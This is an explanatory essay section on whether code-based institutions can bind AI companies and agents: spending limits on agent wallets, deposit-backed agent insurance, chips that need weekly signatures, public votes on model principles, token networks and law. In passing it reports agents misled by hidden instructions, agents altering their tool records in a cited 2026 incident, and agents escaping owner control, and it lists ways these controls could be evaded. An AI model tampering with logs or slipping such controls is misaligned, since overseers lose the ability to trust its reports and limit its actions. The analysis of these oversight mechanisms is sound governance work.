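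Attackers can use AI readers too, so it matters who has the best one. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public, but gave defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models of similar ability to become widely available within six to twelve months. A delay like this can give defenders time to repair contracts before most attackers have the same tools. But during the delay, an AI company can have a better reader than any DAO member, and could find a flaw that every public model has missed.

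## Could institutions of this kind bind AI developers or AI agents?

Some people hope to use code to bind even an AI company that can read contracts better than any DAO member. Their proposals range from spending limits on an agent's wallet to chips that stop working unless international bodies keep approving them. How much each could achieve depends on what the code controls, who can change it, how it gets information from outside the blockchain, and whether the actor it is meant to bind can decline to take part.

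### A spending limit and a promise not to train

Suppose a shop lets an AI agent order its stock. The shop puts $10,000 in digital dollars into a smart contract that pays only approved suppliers, pays at most $200 a day, and accepts the agent's key for 30 days. If a malicious email persuades the agent to send all the money to a stranger, the payment fails. The agent can waste at most $6,000 on useless stock, or $600 if the shop notices after three days.

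Xia and colleagues include spending limits, expiring keys and time-limited delegation in their model of how blockchains could restrict agents. Only two of the 13 Ethereum standards that deal directly with AI agents were final when they wrote, though developers often use standards that are still drafts. Allen and colleagues also suggest circuit breakers, which would suspend an agent's permissions if it began spending unusually fast. The limit has to be in the contract because, as Algithami explains, whoever has a wallet's key controls its assets, so an agent with the shop's main key would have no limit.

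Code works well here because it holds the money and needs no information about the outside world. The shop can change the limit, but the agent can't unless it finds a bug or deceives the shop. The agent could still spend money from another source, which is a serious gap if it escapes its owner's control, since the unstoppable agents that Allen and colleagues describe might have their own wallets. Circle and Tether, two of the main issuers of digital dollars, can freeze their tokens, but that protection comes from the companies and the authorities that instruct them.

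Suppose an AI company promises not to train a model above a certain size, and deposits $100 million in a contract that will confiscate the money if it breaks the promise. The contract can't monitor or stop training in a data centre, so someone would have to discover the breach and report it through an oracle. If the chance of discovery is 50%, the expected penalty is $50 million. That is far less than the value of a model worth $1 billion to the company, which would keep the model even if it lost the deposit.

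The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists four ways to check what AI developers do: human audits, software records that are hard to falsify, hardware that produces evidence of how it is used, and protection for whistleblowers. A smart contract could act on the findings, but it can't make a company let auditors in or install the hardware.

Allen and colleagues describe a way to shift the burden of proof to developers, who would lose a deposit unless they proved that they had trained a model as voters had decided. Current methods for producing such proofs fall far short of what the most advanced models would require. A proof about one model also can't show that the developer didn't train another elsewhere, so it couldn't verify a promise not to train.

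### Deposits that a company can lose

Deposits are more useful when misconduct leaves a record. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) built a system for companies that provide AI agents. A company makes a specific promise, for example that its agent will email only people on a given list, and backs it with a deposit in a smart contract. The company can't change the promise or the payout later, but it can register a new promise.

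Software attached to the agent records each use of a tool, such as sending an email or deleting a file. After every record, it sends the user a signed fingerprint of the log up to that point, so any later change to the log is detectable. A user who believes the agent broke a promise files a claim and puts up a bond. The company then has three days to give the log to an independent verifier, who compares it with the fingerprints and applies the rule.

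If the company doesn't produce a matching log, the user wins, so hiding the evidence carries the same penalty as a proven breach. The fingerprints also guard against agents that tamper with records. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents had altered what their tools reported in about 7% of the transcripts investigators reviewed.

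Hua and colleagues tried the system on three sets of tests. It detected at least one violation in 63.6% of the 709 runs that contained any. It caught more than 90% of successful attacks in a test where outsiders misled agents with hidden instructions, but only 16–19% of the runs with violations in a customer-service test, where customers often gave or refused consent in ordinary conversation, which the system couldn't check. When the researchers had agents record such information in a fixed format, the overall detection rate rose to 79.8%. The system also raised false alarms in 7.4% of the runs without a violation.

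If a company can save money by testing its agent less carefully, the payout for each breach should exceed the saving per breach divided by the chance of detection. With a 63.6% chance of detection, the payout should be about 1.6 times the saving. With a 16% chance, it should be more than six times the saving, even if every affected user files a claim.

The reserve can also run out. In Hua and colleagues' example, a company deposits 1 ether and promises 0.1 ether per breach, so ten successful claims empty the reserve. The company could stage breaches in ten of its own sessions and pay the whole deposit back to itself before any customer files a claim. Hua and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but point out that anyone could see the empty reserve, so the trick would damage the company's reputation and work only once.

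The design assumes that the company installs the recording software honestly, which is reasonable if the company wants to reassure its customers but not if it wants to hide something. Nothing compels a company to take part, though large customers could refuse to buy agents without this insurance. The system also covers only rules that a program can check. For example, it can check that a user approved a command, but not what the command then did.

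*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes similar contracts for more complicated work. They would withhold payment if an agent exceeded its limit on computing power or used forbidden data, and an AI judge would decide whether the finished work met the terms. The judge would be the oracle, so anyone who could choose or mislead it could control the payment.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes preventing breaches instead of punishing them. An agent works inside a sealed environment, where it must prove that each action respects an agreement before the action can run. Because the environment controls every tool the agent can use, code can enforce agreements about bookings and documents as well as tokens. This should hold even against a malicious agent, provided that the agent has no other way out and the descriptions of its tools are accurate. But enforcement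 can't repair a badly written agreement, and a developer that owns a data centre has no need to work inside someone else's sealed environment.

### Chips that need permission to keep running

A contract would have far more power over AI developers if it controlled their computers. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, suggested fitting industrial AI hardware with a chip that lets the hardware run only if it receives "3/3 signatures once a week from major international bodies", at least one of which would have no military ties. If AI showed signs of catastrophic danger, the bodies could stop signing. Buterin wanted to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for one or two years to give people time to prepare. He would turn to this scheme only if legal liability wasn't enough.

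The same signatures would work for every device, so the bodies couldn't authorize one company's chips without authorizing everyone else's. Buterin adds that the chips could require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, which would stop the bodies from passing them secretly to a favoured user. He expects ordinary laws to exempt militaries, which he regards as the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. Exemptions would be much harder to grant if every chip depended on the same signatures.

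Under this scheme, code would control AI chips, which developers can't do without. It wouldn't need an oracle, because the three bodies would judge the danger themselves, but it would be only as good as their judgement. Requiring all three signatures could also cause unnecessary shutdowns. Suppose that in a normal week each body has a 1% chance of failing to sign because of a technical fault or a political dispute. If these failures are independent, the world's AI chips would stop about once every 34 weeks. If two signatures were enough, they would stop about once every 65 years.

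In an emergency, requiring all three bodies to sign is better than requiring only two. Suppose each body independently has a 10% chance of signing when it should refuse. All three will do so only 0.1% of the time, but at least two will do so 2.8% of the time. The stricter rule therefore makes it hard to bribe the bodies into ignoring a danger, but it also lets any one of them threaten to shut down everyone's chips. Buterin argues that the switch would do developers little harm until someone needed it, but this is true only if all three bodies are reliable and none uses its veto to bargain.

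Developers could avoid the scheme by using older chips or buying from a manufacturer that left the mechanism out. Buterin suggests random inspections, but these would work only in countries that let the inspectors in. He also calls the scheme an imperfect stopgap, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years. *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call* (Basu, 2026) reports that he still favoured a large cut in computing power in March 2026, when he opposed Senator Sanders's proposal to halt AI data centres.

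The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) proposed chips that could guarantee compliance with agreed rules. It predicted that a concerted research effort could produce convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. Even if a prototype worked, getting every major manufacturer to use the design would remain a political problem.

### Public votes on how a model behaves

Other proposals would give the public a say in the principles AI models are trained to follow. In Collective Constitutional AI, a project that involved Anthropic, members of the public suggested and voted on principles for a model. Allen and colleagues report that the resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on standard principles. OpenAI funded similar experiments. One of them, Inclusive.AI, used DAO-style voting to study how token distribution affected the results and whether people considered the results fair.

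None of these votes bound a company. In each case, the company kept the model, carried out the training and could change the principles later. Allen and colleagues conclude that AI companies have explored community governance of alignment (making models act on human values) but haven't meaningfully put it into practice.

Allen and colleagues suggest several obstacles, though they admit that the exact ones are difficult to identify. Public opinion shifted during the experiments, the participants weren't always representative, and views on divisive questions were hard to combine. AI companies also have little incentive to give up control. Some have adopted unusual corporate structures meant to protect the public interest, but these have proved vulnerable to pressure from stakeholders who control resources such as computing power. Incentives are probably the most important obstacle, since better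 polling methods wouldn't give a company a reason to obey the result.

Some decisions also suit a public vote better than others. Few people could usefully review the vast amount of text used in early training, or choose a model's internal structure. The public could more easily discuss the model's values, the smaller datasets that shape its behaviour, or how safe it should be before release. Some of these questions are also technical, so a few experts might end up making most of the decisions.

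A community can get around a company's reluctance by adapting a model that anyone may download. Allen and colleagues imagine different communities governing different versions. Each community would control its own version, but not the original developer or people who prefer another version.

### A network governed by token

Bittensor comes closer to a DAO for AI. It is a blockchain network that rewards people with its token, TAO, for work such as training models, organized into projects called subnets. Allen and colleagues say it governs subnets by token-weighted voting. But according to Bittensor's documentation, the network had no on-chain voting as of mid-2026, and three people, the "Triumvirate", controlled privileged operations. Bittensor had designed a replacement in which two of the three could send a proposal on to a wider review. Under the design in its guide, voters could cancel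 an approved proposal if at least 51% opposed it, but the Triumvirate and the people who make proposals would still be hand-picked.

A dispute in April 2026 showed how little such a network can do to keep a developer from leaving. Covenant AI had used Bittensor to train a model with 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what a model does. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026) reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, announced the company's departure and accused Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of controlling the Triumvirate, cutting off Covenant's rewards, and selling tokens to pressure the company.

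Steeves denied being able to suspend rewards. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), he said he had sold less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams and had no privileges beyond those of other token holders. He didn't respond to the claim that he controlled the Triumvirate, so it is unclear from the public record who was in charge.

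Whoever was right, Covenant could leave Bittensor. It gave up future rewards there and said it would continue its work elsewhere. The freedom to leave protects developers from a network's insiders, much as the option of moving to Hive protected Steem's users. It also means a token network can't make a developer follow a safety rule that costs more than the network's rewards are worth.

### What the law adds

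A law can apply to a company that never agreed to it. A regulator can demand documents and inspect buildings, and courts can seize assets held outside smart contracts. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the publication Transformer, describes three major proposals by members of the US Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December 2026.

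Government involvement doesn't guarantee enforcement. In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies signed commitments at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, criticizes them for leaving audits to the companies' own boards and giving no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. Reuters reported in December that six companies had since agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. But without a penalty, a company could lose less by breaking such a promise than by breaking one backed by a deposit in a smart contract.

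Regulators also have difficulty finding out what happens in a data centre. The United Nations notes that recent rules rely partly on developers' own reports. Code could help by producing records that a company can't secretly alter, which an inspector or a court could use. The law could force companies to keep those records and manufacturers to install controls in their chips.

| Route | What it needs | How someone could capture or avoid it |
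|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | Money in the contract and an owner who controls the limit | Deceive the owner, exploit a bug or use other money |
| Deposit | Honest records, a verifier and a large enough penalty | Mislead the verifier, stage claims or refuse to join |
| Chip signatures | Cooperation from every major chipmaker and reliable signers | Put pressure on a signer, tamper with chips or use older ones |
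| Public vote on behaviour | A company willing to obey | Pack the electorate, choose the questions or ignore the result |
| Token network | Developers who value its rewards | Buy votes where tokens carry them, control the upgrade keys or leave |
| Law | Evidence, a determined regulator and working courts | Lobby for weak rules, win an exemption or move abroad |

### Which DAO failures would remain?

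Many DAO takeovers depended on votes that anyone could buy. If a body gave votes to appointed members or verified people, an attacker couldn't gain control by buying cheap tokens or taking out a flash loan. They could still bribe voters or create false identities, but both are harder to do quickly and on a large scale than buying tokens. BonkDAO's losses are therefore weak evidence against Buterin's scheme, in which nobody can buy a signature on the open market.

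Drift's losses are more relevant, because attackers could trick the three bodies in Buterin's scheme into signing the wrong thing, as they tricked Drift's council. A panel that votes on technical rules for AI training could misread a proposal, as Tornado Cash's members did. Turnout in a large public vote would probably remain low, because each person would still have little influence and a lot to read. Any institution that can amend its rules also has to protect the power to amend them, however it distributes votes.

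AI developers are easier to constrain than DAO attackers in one respect, because they have names, offices and bank accounts, while most DAO attackers are known only by a blockchain address. But a DAO's code controls the treasury that an attacker wants. Under most of these proposals, the code would hold a deposit or a stream of rewards, while the developer kept the model, the staff and the data centre. The company might therefore be free to ignore the result of a vote, even if the vote was fair and nobody could buy it.

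Mistakes would also be harder to undo. Validators have sometimes frozen stolen tokens or returned them to their owners, but they can't recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it.
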